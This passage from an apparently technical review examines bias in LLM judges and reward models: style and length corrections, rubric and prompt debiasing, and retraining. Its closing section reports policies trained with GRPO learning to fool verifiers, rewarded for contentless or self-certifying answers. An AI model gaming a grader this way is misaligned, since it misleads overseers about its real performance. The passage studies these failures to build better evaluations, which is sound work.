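Style control also corrects the gold measure, the human votes, assuming that a preference for style is separate from quality. That assumption suits someone who wants to know which model is most often right, but it is less suitable for someone choosing a chatbot that people will enjoy reading.

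Later additions show how hard it is to draw this line. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji counts and a tone label to the regression. Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the corrected Arena ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. But answers with a very negative tone beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them, which made the tone part of the task.

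The effect of style also varies between tasks. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in August 2025 the site found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model for the search ranking. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that also corrects for loading time. Slow loading can come from a slow server, which is unrelated to answer quality, or from longer reasoning, which may improve the answer, so this correction too could remove some quality from the scores.

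Position is the easiest feature to correct for because it is not a property of the answer. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a May 2026 correction for voters who favoured the answer on the left in a new type of comparison. A second correction offsets an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

Style control is partly a response to the worry that a polished answer can hide mistakes. In July 2026 Arena introduced a more direct approach, in which search agents check the factual claims in a sample of answers. An optional ranking weights these results at 25% and human votes at 75%. The factual scores and vote scores were only weakly correlated across models, so subtracting style from the votes would probably not have revealed the factual errors. The same month, Arena described a reward model that supplies votes on new models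 until enough people have voted. Corrections to the ranking method now have to account for the biases of automated judges as well as those of people.

### Subtracting the average score at each length

A reward model gives every answer its own score, so its scores can be corrected without knowing which model wrote which answer. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

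$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(\text{length of } x)$$

The method estimates the bias at a given length as the average score of answers of about that length. Suppose answers of around 1,000 characters average 2.0 points and answers of around 2,000 characters average 2.6. A short answer with 2.7 points is then 0.7 above the average for its length, while a long one with 3.0 points is only 0.4 above, so the correction ranks the short answer higher despite its lower original score.

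A plain average depends heavily on how wide a range of lengths it covers. The preferred version therefore uses local regression, which fits a line through answers of similar length, gives the closest ones the most weight and reduces the influence of outliers. Correcting 300,000 scores this way takes 30 seconds on one processor.

The method needs enough answers at every length and a bias that changes gradually with length. Both conditions are easy to check or at least plausible. It also makes a stronger assumption, that long answers are on average no better than short ones. If longer answers are better, average scores should rise with length, and the correction removes a real difference in quality.

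Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models from 2024 or earlier on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Local regression raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average, compared with 2.18 for a fixed penalty per character. The effect of local regression ranged from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of 9.2. It also reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02, whereas the fixed penalty reduced it only to 0.21. Applying the same method to markdown raised accuracy by 1.86 points.

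These gains suggest that the reward models overrated length on RewardBench, but they don't show how well the calibration works once best-of-*n* selects for high calibrated scores. In a test of one kind of training, the researchers had a reward model choose the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained Llama 3 8B on these pairs. With one of the two reward models, calibration raised the trained model's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 41.8% to 51.4% and shortened its average answer from 2,404 to 1,867 characters.

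That win rate favours the correction because it also discounts length. The average on eight other benchmarks, including tests of maths and general knowledge, is a more independent check. It was 62.7 before training, 60.5 after training on the original scores and 61.9 after training on the corrected ones. The correction therefore prevented about two thirds of the drop, but the average was still lower than before training.

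When length and quality are correlated, Huang and colleagues add a constant that controls how much of the estimated bias to subtract. The value of this constant cannot be determined from the scores.

### Two explanations for the same verdicts

This gap is not due to a lack of data. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (a different group from the one that studied judges' activations), prove that comparisons alone cannot separate the quality of individual answers from a bias towards one of their features. Their model of the judge is

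$$P(\text{judge picks } a \text{ over } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_a - \theta_b + c(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\right)$$

where *θ* is the quality of each answer, *x* is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, *c* is the length bias and *κ* is the advantage of being shown first. Now choose any number *δ*, replace every *θ* by *θ* + *δx* and replace *c* by *c* − *δ*. The quality gap grows by *δ*(*x*ₐ − *x*ᵦ), the bias part shrinks by the same amount, and every predicted verdict is unchanged.

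In the smallest example, answer A is short with quality 1, answer B is long with quality 0, and the judge's length bias is 1. The bias exactly offsets B's lower quality, so, ignoring order effects, the judge picks each answer half the time. It would do the same if both answers had quality 1 and the bias were 0. Repeating the comparison, however many times, would not show whether the judge is biased or the answers are equally good.

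The verdicts determine the position effect *κ*, because the evaluator can show the same two answers in both orders. But each answer has only one length, so the evaluator can't isolate the effect of length in the same way. The verdicts determine only each answer's apparent quality, *θ* + *cx*, up to a constant shared by all answers, and not *θ* and *cx* separately.

Statistical software still returns a value for *c* because the researcher also supplies a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data. The usual prior says that qualities and biases are probably close to zero. Writing *φ* for apparent quality and *N* for the number of answers, the resulting estimate is

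$$\hat{c} = \frac{\lambda N\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, x)}{\lambda N\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + 1/\tau^2}$$

A larger *λ* keeps the qualities closer to zero, and a smaller *τ* does the same for the bias. The covariance measures how far apparent quality rises with length, and the formula attributes that rise to bias. In effect, the prior assumes that true quality is unrelated to length. Four answers show what this does:

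| Answer | Long? | Apparent quality | Quality if bias is 1 | Quality if bias is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Yes | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two columns fit the verdicts equally well. With *λ* = 1 and 1/*τ*² = 0.1, the formula gives a bias of 0.91, close to the fourth column, where long and short answers are equally good on average. It gives the same result if the fifth column is true and the long answers really are better, in which case it overestimates the bias. In the two-answer example, it can underestimate the bias, because both answers have the same apparent quality and the estimate is therefore 0 even if the true bias is 1.

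To confirm the proof on real judges, Xu and colleagues fixed *c* at different values, refitted the qualities each time and measured how well the model fitted the verdicts. In all 48 sets of verdicts, changing *c* changed the fit by 0.0000 nats, the unit of log-likelihood. Sets with 26 times as many comparisons gave the same result, as the algebra guarantees.

The proof applies when every answer has its own quality value, as in local-regression calibration. Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena style control instead use one quality value per model. Because a model's answers vary in length, the verdicts then determine a length coefficient, but only because the regression assumes that a model's long answers are no better than its short ones, apart from differences attributed to the difficulty of the instruction.

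### When the correction helps

Xu and colleagues first tested the correction where its assumption holds. They built sets of 30 answers to factual questions out of true and false statements, so they knew the quality of each answer. Independently of quality, some answers also had clauses that sounded authoritative but added no information. Fifteen judges compared the answers, and the researchers counted how many of the five fully correct ones ranked in the top five.

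| Judge | Sets of answers | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

The share found rose by 0.20 to 0.32 for these five cheap judges. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen are statistically significant. The other three judges had too few sets of answers for any gain to reach significance. Removing the part of each score that length predicts worked equally well, at an average of 0.85. Showing each pair in both orders and taking the majority verdict did not help.

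Seven stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, found all five correct answers without correction, so they had no room to improve. Their perfect results may reflect the ease of the task as much as the judges' ability. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred short answers, the correction lowered the share of correct answers found from 0.93 to 0.87.

The results also depend on what counts as length. Between versions with equal content, GPT-4o-mini chose the one with authoritative-sounding clauses every time, but it penalised obvious filler. A word-count correction would treat both kinds of added text alike.

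The assumption fails on other data. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, longer summaries got better ratings. Correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries found from 0.52 to 0.43. In Nectar, which has seven ranked answers per prompt, the share of the best answers found fell from 0.58 to 0.52. The Nectar loss is less clear evidence of harm, because GPT-4 produced the reference ranking and rewards detail.

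LLMBar contains pairs in which the worse answer was designed to look attractive. In one part of the benchmark, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 40% of pairs, although the longer answer was better in only 13%. A correction for length and format raised agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs, where the judge's preference for length matched the labels, agreement stayed about the same, going from 94% to 93%. Xu and colleagues used the human labels to fit this correction, so their result does not show that an evaluator could have found it from the verdicts alone.

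In a simulation, the benefit shrank steadily as the correlation between quality and length increased. It became a loss at a correlation of about 0.45, or between 0.22 and 0.60 in other configurations. To use this threshold, an evaluator needs to know the correlation, which requires an independent measure of quality.

### Trusted labels and paired versions

An evaluator can get that measure by collecting a small number of trusted comparisons, called anchors, from people or a much stronger judge. The evaluator then applies the correction only if the corrected scores agree with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected ones. Xu and colleagues tested this rule with different numbers of anchors. For each number, they drew anchors 100 times for each of 60 sets of answers, which gave 6,000 decisions.

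With five anchors, the rule wrongly switched the correction on twice. With ten or more it never did, though 60 sets are too few to rule out an error rate of up to 6%. When the correction would have helped, the rule switched it on in only 22% of cases with five anchors and 59% with forty. With forty anchors, the average share of correct answers found was 0.76, compared with about 0.61 for uncorrected scores and 0.85 with the correction always on.

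The forty anchors cost about $0.14 from a strong judge, ten times as much as all the cheap judge's verdicts on the same set. The rule depends on the anchors being right and representative of the other answers. That is plausible for a random sample labelled by people, but a stronger judge is a riskier source because it may share the bias.

The other remedy is to have the judge compare two versions of the same answer. The evaluator writes a short and a long version of each answer with the same content and gives both the same quality value. Quality then cancels out, and only the effects of length and position remain. If the judge picks the long version in 73% of these comparisons, averaged over both orders, the length bias is about ln(0.73/0.27), or 1.0.

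With this design, the verdicts contain information about the bias. Moving *c* one unit from its best value in either direction worsened the fit, by up to 10.8 nats with 8 pairs of versions and 172.7 nats with 40. On the same data, this shift did not change the fit of the ordinary analysis, which gives each version its own quality value. A weak prior changed the estimate by only 0.09 on average, but a strong one changed it by 0.66.

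Paired versions are useful when the evaluator controls how the answers are written, as in a test of a judge before deployment. They can't be used to correct old votes on answers that exist in only one version. Like Soumik's expansion pairs, they also work only if the longer version adds nothing readers value. To apply the estimate to other answers, an evaluator must also assume that the judge reacts to length in those answers the same way.

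### How far a few gold labels go

Evaluators who have some gold labels can also correct a judge's average error directly, without naming any bias. Suppose a judge marks 10,000 of a model's answers and passes 70%. Experts check another 200, of which the judge passed 72% and the experts 66%. The judge was too generous by 6 points, so the corrected estimate is 64%. In general, with *s* for an expert's verdict (1 or 0) and *s̃* for the judge's,

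$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

where the judge alone marks *N* answers and both mark *n* others. The method, called prediction-powered inference, is right on average whatever the cause of the judge's errors. It needs accurate labels and a random sample of the model's answers, both of which the evaluator can usually arrange.

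Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out a limit on how many labels this can save. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge and the best unbiased method, each gold label counts for at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²) labels used without the judge, where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. If the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the tested model gives a good answer, *ρ*² is at most one half, so each label counts for at most two.

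For example, if a model's true score is 80% and experts label 400 answers, the standard error is 2 points. Adding a judge that agrees with the experts 80% of the time can reduce the error to 1.4 points at best, the same as having experts label 800 answers. In tests with models from 2024 and earlier on MMLU and MT-Bench, the benefit was often smaller. Judges reduced the number of expert labels needed by more than half mainly when strong judges graded a much weaker model.

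Evaluators still need labels even when a judge has high agreement with experts. A judge that agrees with experts on 85% of answers can overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15. It can even reverse a ranking. Suppose several models answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each model correctly answers every question the judge gets right, plus some the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so the best model receives the lowest score. The evaluator therefore has to estimate the judge's error separately for each new model.

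The factor of two is not a universal limit. If the judge makes half as many errors as the tested model, the bound rises to four. Larger savings are also possible on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is enough data to train a specialised judge.

However, this kind of correction shifts the scores of all a model's answers by the same amount. That is enough to rank finished models, but it does not help in GRPO, where subtracting the group's mean cancels the shift. To change what a policy learns, a correction has to change the answers' scores relative to each other.

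## Can prompts, rubrics or retraining make the judge itself less biased?

Developers can change how a judge arrives at its scores instead of adjusting them afterwards. The cheapest methods change only the prompt or the number of calls. In an order swap, the judge compares each pair of answers twice, reversing their order the second time, and the pair counts as a tie if the verdicts disagree. Developers can also ask the judge to write an analysis before its verdict, so that the analysis can influence the verdict. A rubric splits quality into criteria such as accuracy and completeness, which the judge scores separately. Other prompts warn the judge about a particular bias, or ask it to criticise its first verdict and then decide again. Retraining costs more and changes the judge's weights, using pairs in which the worse answer has the feature the judge tends to favour.

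Most of these methods reduce the targeted bias in at least some judges. Several also erase real differences between answers, which a test of the targeted bias alone would miss.

### Nine strategies on the same pairs

Soumik compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt, on the same five judges from 2025. The combined strategy asks for rubric scores and reasoning in one prompt, then swaps the order of the answers. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human labels for five of the nine strategies. The first number in each cell is for 400 pairs from MT-Bench, and the second is for 200 of LLMBar's deliberately misleading pairs.

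| Judge | Plain prompt | Order swap | Rubric | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.0 / 84.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 60.0 / 74.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 64.0 / 71.9 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 67.2 / 58.5 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
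| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 82.0 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

On MT-Bench, the combined strategy raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. Both gains remain significant after correction for 20 comparisons, as does Claude's gain of about 7 points from reasoning alone. No strategy clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o, although a test with 400 pairs can miss gains smaller than 4 or 5 points.

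Ties explain part of this pattern. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, so a judge that never calls ties can match at most 76% of the labels. The combined strategy raised Flash's share of ties from 4% to 16%. With the plain prompt, Claude called a tie on 24% of pairs, but its agreement rose when the combined strategy cut that share to 12%. Apparently, many of its original ties were on the wrong pairs.

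On LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie counts as a mistake. With order swapping, a judge gets credit only if it picks the better answer in both orders, so apart from random variation it can't score higher than it would with one order. Swapping lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 0.835 to 0.760, GPT-4o's by 11.1 points and Llama's by 6.5.

How bad this is depends on how ties are scored. When a judge picks a different answer in each order, one of its two verdicts is right. Showing such pairs once, in random order, would give the right verdict about half the time, so an evaluator who gives half a point for a tie would see no loss on average. Soumik counts ties as wrong because many people who use a judge need a definite verdict.

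Higher agreement with people did not always mean less bias. Asking the judges to reason first reduced their preference for markdown, lowering the style score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The combined strategy gave Claude its largest gain in agreement, but Claude's style score rose slightly to 0.73 and its verbosity score went from −0.12 to +0.14. Llama, GPT-4o and Flash also shifted towards longer answers, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted away from them. With 50 pairs per judge, most of these changes are small enough to be noise, but no strategy reduced verbosity bias in all the models.

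### Strict instructions can turn differences into ties

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied judges' preference for answers with citations. For questions that require combining several facts, they made a second version of each answer that added source titles and evidence sentences but no new content. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 preferred the cited version in 85.8% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. With a strict prompt, all three judged every comparison a tie, which is correct because the two versions had the same content.

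The source labels seem to matter more than the evidence or the extra length. In a follow-up test, GPT-5.5 chose the fully cited version 74.5% of the time, but never chose a version that repeated the evidence without naming its source. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalised citations. Those citations were invented, while the ones here pointed to real evidence, which may explain the difference.

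To see what else the instructions removed, the researchers built 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but the cited one left out or weakened necessary support. Two annotators both preferred the complete, uncited answer in 91 of them. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each judge chose the complete answer. The prompts become stricter from top to bottom, and the last row shows TRACE, a two-step protocol that the researchers propose instead.

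| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: pick the better answer | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Citation warning: looking well sourced is not enough | 100 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 99.5 |
| Ignore presentation: disregard citation format, length and polish | 99 | 91 | 82.5 | 97 |
| Correctness first: use support and reasoning only to break ties | 99 | 71.5 | 79 | 43 |
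| Forced tie: call a tie if both final answers are correct and only support, reasoning detail or presentation differs | 2 | 11 | 15 | 52 |
| TRACE | 99 | 100 | 97 | 96.5 |

Claude lost 89 points and GPT-5.5 lost 98 when the forced-tie prompt replaced the plain one, and nearly all the lost verdicts became ties. The judges were mostly following instructions, because the forced-tie prompt tells them to ignore exactly the kind of difference these pairs contain. The correctness-first prompt is more informative because it lets the judge use completeness to break a tie. Claude still called a tie in 28.5% of comparisons with that prompt, and Gemma did in 57%. GPT-5.5 lost almost nothing, so the loss depends on the judge as well as the wording.

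The citation warning had a much better balance of benefits and harms. In another 100 pairs, the cited answer was slightly vaguer, and annotators mostly rated the two answers as tied. GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer in 50.5% of those comparisons with the plain prompt and in none with the warning. Claude and DeepSeek also stopped choosing it. Where the difference between answers was real, these three judges lost at most 3 points with the warning, as the table shows.

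A tie is correct when two answers have the same content, and reasonable when people see no clear difference either. When people consistently prefer one answer, a tie misses that preference. The overall tie rate doesn't distinguish these cases. Accuracy on obvious mistakes doesn't reveal the missed preferences either, since the judges still picked the right answer at least 93% of the time when the other one was wrong.

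TRACE separates presentation from content before the judge compares the answers. In one call, the model converts both answers into records with fixed fields, including the final answer, supporting facts, links in the reasoning and missing support. The records leave out source titles and citation marks. In a second call, the model compares the records without seeing the original answers. This brought the rate of choosing the complete answer back up to between 96.5% and 100% for all five judges tested, and GPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek still called a tie whenever the content was equal.

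The contents of the records matter, because a version that kept only information relevant to correctness could still lose the distinction. However, the records include a field for missing support, so the first call already does some of the judging, and Zhao and colleagues cannot tell how much the second call adds. TRACE also costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call, or about $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5.

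### Clearer rubrics and agreement among judges

When judges disagree about an answer, an ambiguous rubric may be the cause. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether fixing the ambiguity would help. They split each rubric into small clauses, had five judges apply them and found the clauses that caused the most disagreement. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses, often with examples. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses, chosen at random, in the same way.

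The researchers fixed their hypotheses, measures and selection rules in a version-controlled protocol before the evaluation began, but did not register it externally. They measured agreement among judges with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. They would count an increase in α as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its confidence interval excluded zero.

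On SummEval, the collection of rated summaries, α rose from 0.577 to 0.646 after the targeted rewrite. It was 0.572 in the control, so the choice of clauses mattered. But agreement with the expert ratings did not detectably change. Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, went from 0.501 to 0.494, and the confidence interval for the difference was −0.037 to 0.021. The control had the highest τ of the edited rubrics, 0.516, but its lead over the targeted rewrite was not clearly significant.

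Neither kind of agreement met the criteria for an effect on a set of medical conversations or a set of casual dialogues. The medical result is weak evidence because the edits affected only 15% of the items.

A likely explanation is that disagreement among the judges shows which clauses are ambiguous but not how the human raters read them. The editor has to pick a reading, and the judges can then agree on the wrong one. A few human labels for the disputed clauses could settle which reading is right. Three of the five judges and the editor were Claude models, so some of the new agreement may come from wording that suits that model family.

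Some disagreements come from simpler problems. One medical criterion is met only if the response asks no follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded a response that contained only questions. It wrote in its explanation that the response should fail, but marked the criterion as met.

### Warning a judge and asking it to reconsider

A warning targets one known weakness, whereas a rubric edit changes the standard for every answer. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared warnings with self-criticism for seven biases. The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, each tested on 500 examples per bias. In self-criticism, the judge gave a verdict, analysed whether the named bias had affected it, then decided again.

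Self-criticism improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias. The largest gain was for Gemma on verbosity, where accuracy rose from 76.4% to 91.6%. The exception was gpt-oss-120b on position, where the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. Warnings were less consistent. They improved 13 results, worsened 7 and left 1 unchanged, though most of the declines were under one point.

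Warnings worked better than self-criticism against fabricated citations. They raised Claude's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% and Gemma's from 51.0% to 74.8%, while self-criticism raised them to 84.4% and 65.6%. The warning fixed 62 of the 106 examples that Claude originally got wrong, and self-criticism fixed 28. Claude's critiques typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still labelled the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

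A critique prompt can help without naming the exact bias, but naming it helps more. On verbosity, Claude scored 94.0% with no critique, 94.8% when the prompt mentioned only bias in general, 97.8% when it listed all seven biases, and 98.6% when it named verbosity. An outside critic, a small model trained to detect four of the biases, was less reliable and made results worse in 5 of 9 tests on the other three.

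These results could hide overcorrection. Yin and colleagues' tests for citations, confident wording and formatting add the feature only to the wrong answer, as JudgeBiasBench does. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would therefore score 100% on the citation test.

### Retraining on pairs built against the bias

Retraining is meant to teach the judge to distinguish quality from features such as formatting, citations or a confident tone. Zhou and colleagues started with ordinary preference pairs and had GPT-4o write extra rejected answers that combined subtle mistakes with such a feature. For biases that depend on the setting, such as position bias, they instead changed the order of the answers or the surrounding text. GPT-4o then checked whether the original chosen answer was still better, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% of cases that failed.

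They trained prompted judges on a small set of worked examples and then with GRPO, which rewarded each correct verdict. For reward models, they used a rule that compares the chosen answer with all the rejected ones at once:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(r^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(r^+)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s(r_i^-)/\tau}}$$

Here *s* is the score, *r*⁺ is the chosen answer, the *r*ᵢ⁻ are the rejected answers and *τ* controls how strongly score differences affect the loss. With one rejected answer and *τ* = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss is low only when the chosen answer scores above the rejected ones, including those with the attractive features.

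The table shows results on JudgeBiasBench, starting with the bias sensitivity rate, the share of correct verdicts that the cues overturned.

| Judge and training | Verdicts lost | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted, no training | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Same, ordinary pairs | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Same, with bias pairs | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
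| Llama 3.1 8B reward model, ordinary pairs | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% |
| Same, with bias pairs | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |

The bias pairs account for much of the improvement, with little loss on general benchmarks. The prompted Qwen judge scored 0.7 to 3.7 points lower on four general benchmarks than it did after training on ordinary pairs. In the same comparison, the Llama reward model scored slightly higher on three and 4 points lower on the fourth.

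However, the last column shows that the cues made both judges less accurate before retraining but more accurate afterwards. Most of the style cues in the benchmark appear on the worse answer, as they did in the training pairs, so the judges may have learned to treat a citation or a confident tone as evidence of a mistake. Other changes made during rewriting could also have made the pairs easier to judge. A test with the same cues on the better answers would distinguish the two explanations.

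In RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the better answer is longer or more heavily formatted in Easy pairs, the worse answer is in Hard pairs, and the styles match in Normal pairs. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to bring a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B closer to this ideal without collecting new data. They changed how much each of 74,508 training pairs counted and retrained the model.

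The new weight of pair *j* is

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{+} d\mu)_j$$

The matrix *χ* contains estimates of how the model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard pairs would change if each training pair had more weight. The vector *dμ* is the desired change, here a higher loss on Easy pairs and a lower one on the others. The pseudo-inverse *χ*⁺ gives the smallest set of weight changes that should produce it, and *α* scales these changes. If a pair's weight is negative, as it was for about 5% of pairs, the method swaps the chosen and rejected answers.

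Averaged over five training runs, accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. Accuracy on Easy pairs fell by almost the same amount, from 87.6% to 73.6%, so overall accuracy barely changed. The model relied less on style but was no better at recognising quality. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, it lost 1.4 points.

Accuracy fell much more than the Easy average on Easy pairs whose prompts sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The right response to these prompts is an answer rather than a refusal, and accuracy on them dropped from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer had beaten a short refusal. The method had reduced the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, apparently in part because the preferred response was longer. Restoring the weights to 1 removed about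 two thirds of the drop and kept the gain on Hard pairs.

Wang and colleagues also tested a cruder version that set the weights from the difference in word count alone, so that a pair counted less if its chosen answer was longer. Accuracy rose to 72.0% on Hard pairs but fell to 46.3%, below chance, on Easy pairs. The correction had turned a preference for longer, more formatted answers into a preference for plainer ones, and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points. This baseline used steep weights, so a gentler correction for length might do less harm.

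### What a fair test has to measure

A judge that called every pair a tie would be useless but have a bias score of zero on all of Soumik's controlled pairs. A fair test therefore needs pairs that differ in quality, some only subtly, and has to count ties separately for pairs where people see a difference and pairs where they do not.

Evaluators also need the targeted feature to appear on the better answer as often as on the worse one, so that they can compare accuracy in the two cases. On RM-Bench, Easy accuracy minus Hard accuracy was 45.2 points for the original reward model, 17.0 after the full reweighting and −25.7 after the length-only version. The length-only version would have looked best on Hard accuracy alone. Evaluators need to report average accuracy alongside this difference, because a judge that guesses at random has no gap.

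Other biases need to be measured separately, before and after the change. In Soumik's results, for example, Claude's agreement with people rose while its style and verbosity scores worsened. Yin and colleagues tested each warning only on the bias it named, so they would not have noticed if a warning about length changed how the judges treated formatting.

Common auditing advice covers only part of this. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part method that Google published in October 2026. Google recommends scoring the same output repeatedly, comparing verdicts with those of human experts, and using several judges or a separate prompt for each criterion.

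For the comparison with experts, Google advises correcting for chance agreement. Cohen's κ, a common measure of this kind, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance. If 95 of 100 outputs are acceptable and a judge passes all 100, it agrees with the experts 95% of the time, but chance agreement is also 95%, so κ is 0. This exposes a judge that never finds a mistake.

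The other two checks cannot replace human labels. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will give perfectly stable verdicts despite its bias. Google also suggests that consensus between different models can reveal worsening evaluations without immediate human review, but models can share a bias. Han and Kim raised consensus among judges without bringing them any closer to the experts.

The pairs used to test a correction should also play no part in designing it. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to calculate their weights and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings. Pairs set aside from the start would give a more reliable estimate, but only for answers like those in the test. A policy optimised against the corrected judge may write very different answers.

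## Which of a judge's flaws does training exploit?

A flaw in a judge affects training only if the policy produces answers that trigger it and the judge rewards them. If a judge accepts every blank answer but the policy never writes one, training can't reinforce blank answers. Testing the judge alone can reveal its flaws, but not which ones a policy will learn to exploit.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a case in which the judge that did better on a fixed set of answers was worse for training. They trained policies on maths problems and graded the answers with fixed rules. Because the rules often missed correct answers in an unusual format, a verifier, an LLM judge that compares an answer with the correct one, rechecked everything the rules rejected. On a fixed set of these rejected answers, a small DeepSeek model recognised 49% of the correct ones.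 A version fine-tuned for the task recognised 62% and was also right more often when it accepted an answer. Yet the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier learned to fool it, while the policy trained with the original model did not. The best average score on six maths benchmarks was 55.6 for the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier, 57.3 for the one trained with the original model, and 55.0 for one trained with the rules alone.

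### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain such cases with two rates. The propensity is the share of the policy's answers, before training, that are of a kind the judge might wrongly accept. The false-positive rate is the share of those answers that the judge does accept. Multiplying the two by the number of answers per training step, *N*, gives the exposure, the expected number of rewarded answers of that kind per step:

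$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. Contentless answers make up 2% of them, and the judge accepts 61% of these, so about 3.1 earn a reward. Self-certifying answers, which declare themselves correct without solving the problem, make up 0.5%, and the judge accepts 90% of these, so about 1.2 earn a reward. The policy is rewarded for contentless answers nearly three times as often, so it learns to write those first, even though an audit of the judge would rank accepting self-certifying answers as the worse flaw.

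To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, with GRPO. They looked for 14 kinds of contentless or self-certifying answer but found only 19 examples among the model's 174,760 answers, so they planted such answers in a round of fine-tuning before GRPO. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy so that the same flaw in the same judge could have a high propensity in one run and a low one in another.

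The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps each and used seven judges. Three of the runs had no planted answers. In each run, the judge's verdict was the only reward. The researchers counted a flaw as exploited when the share of wrong but accepted answers of one kind was at least 5 percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive evaluations.

The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of a flaw's false-positive rate and its propensity. That flaw also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 runs and the highest propensity in 2, but in 5 runs it had neither. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

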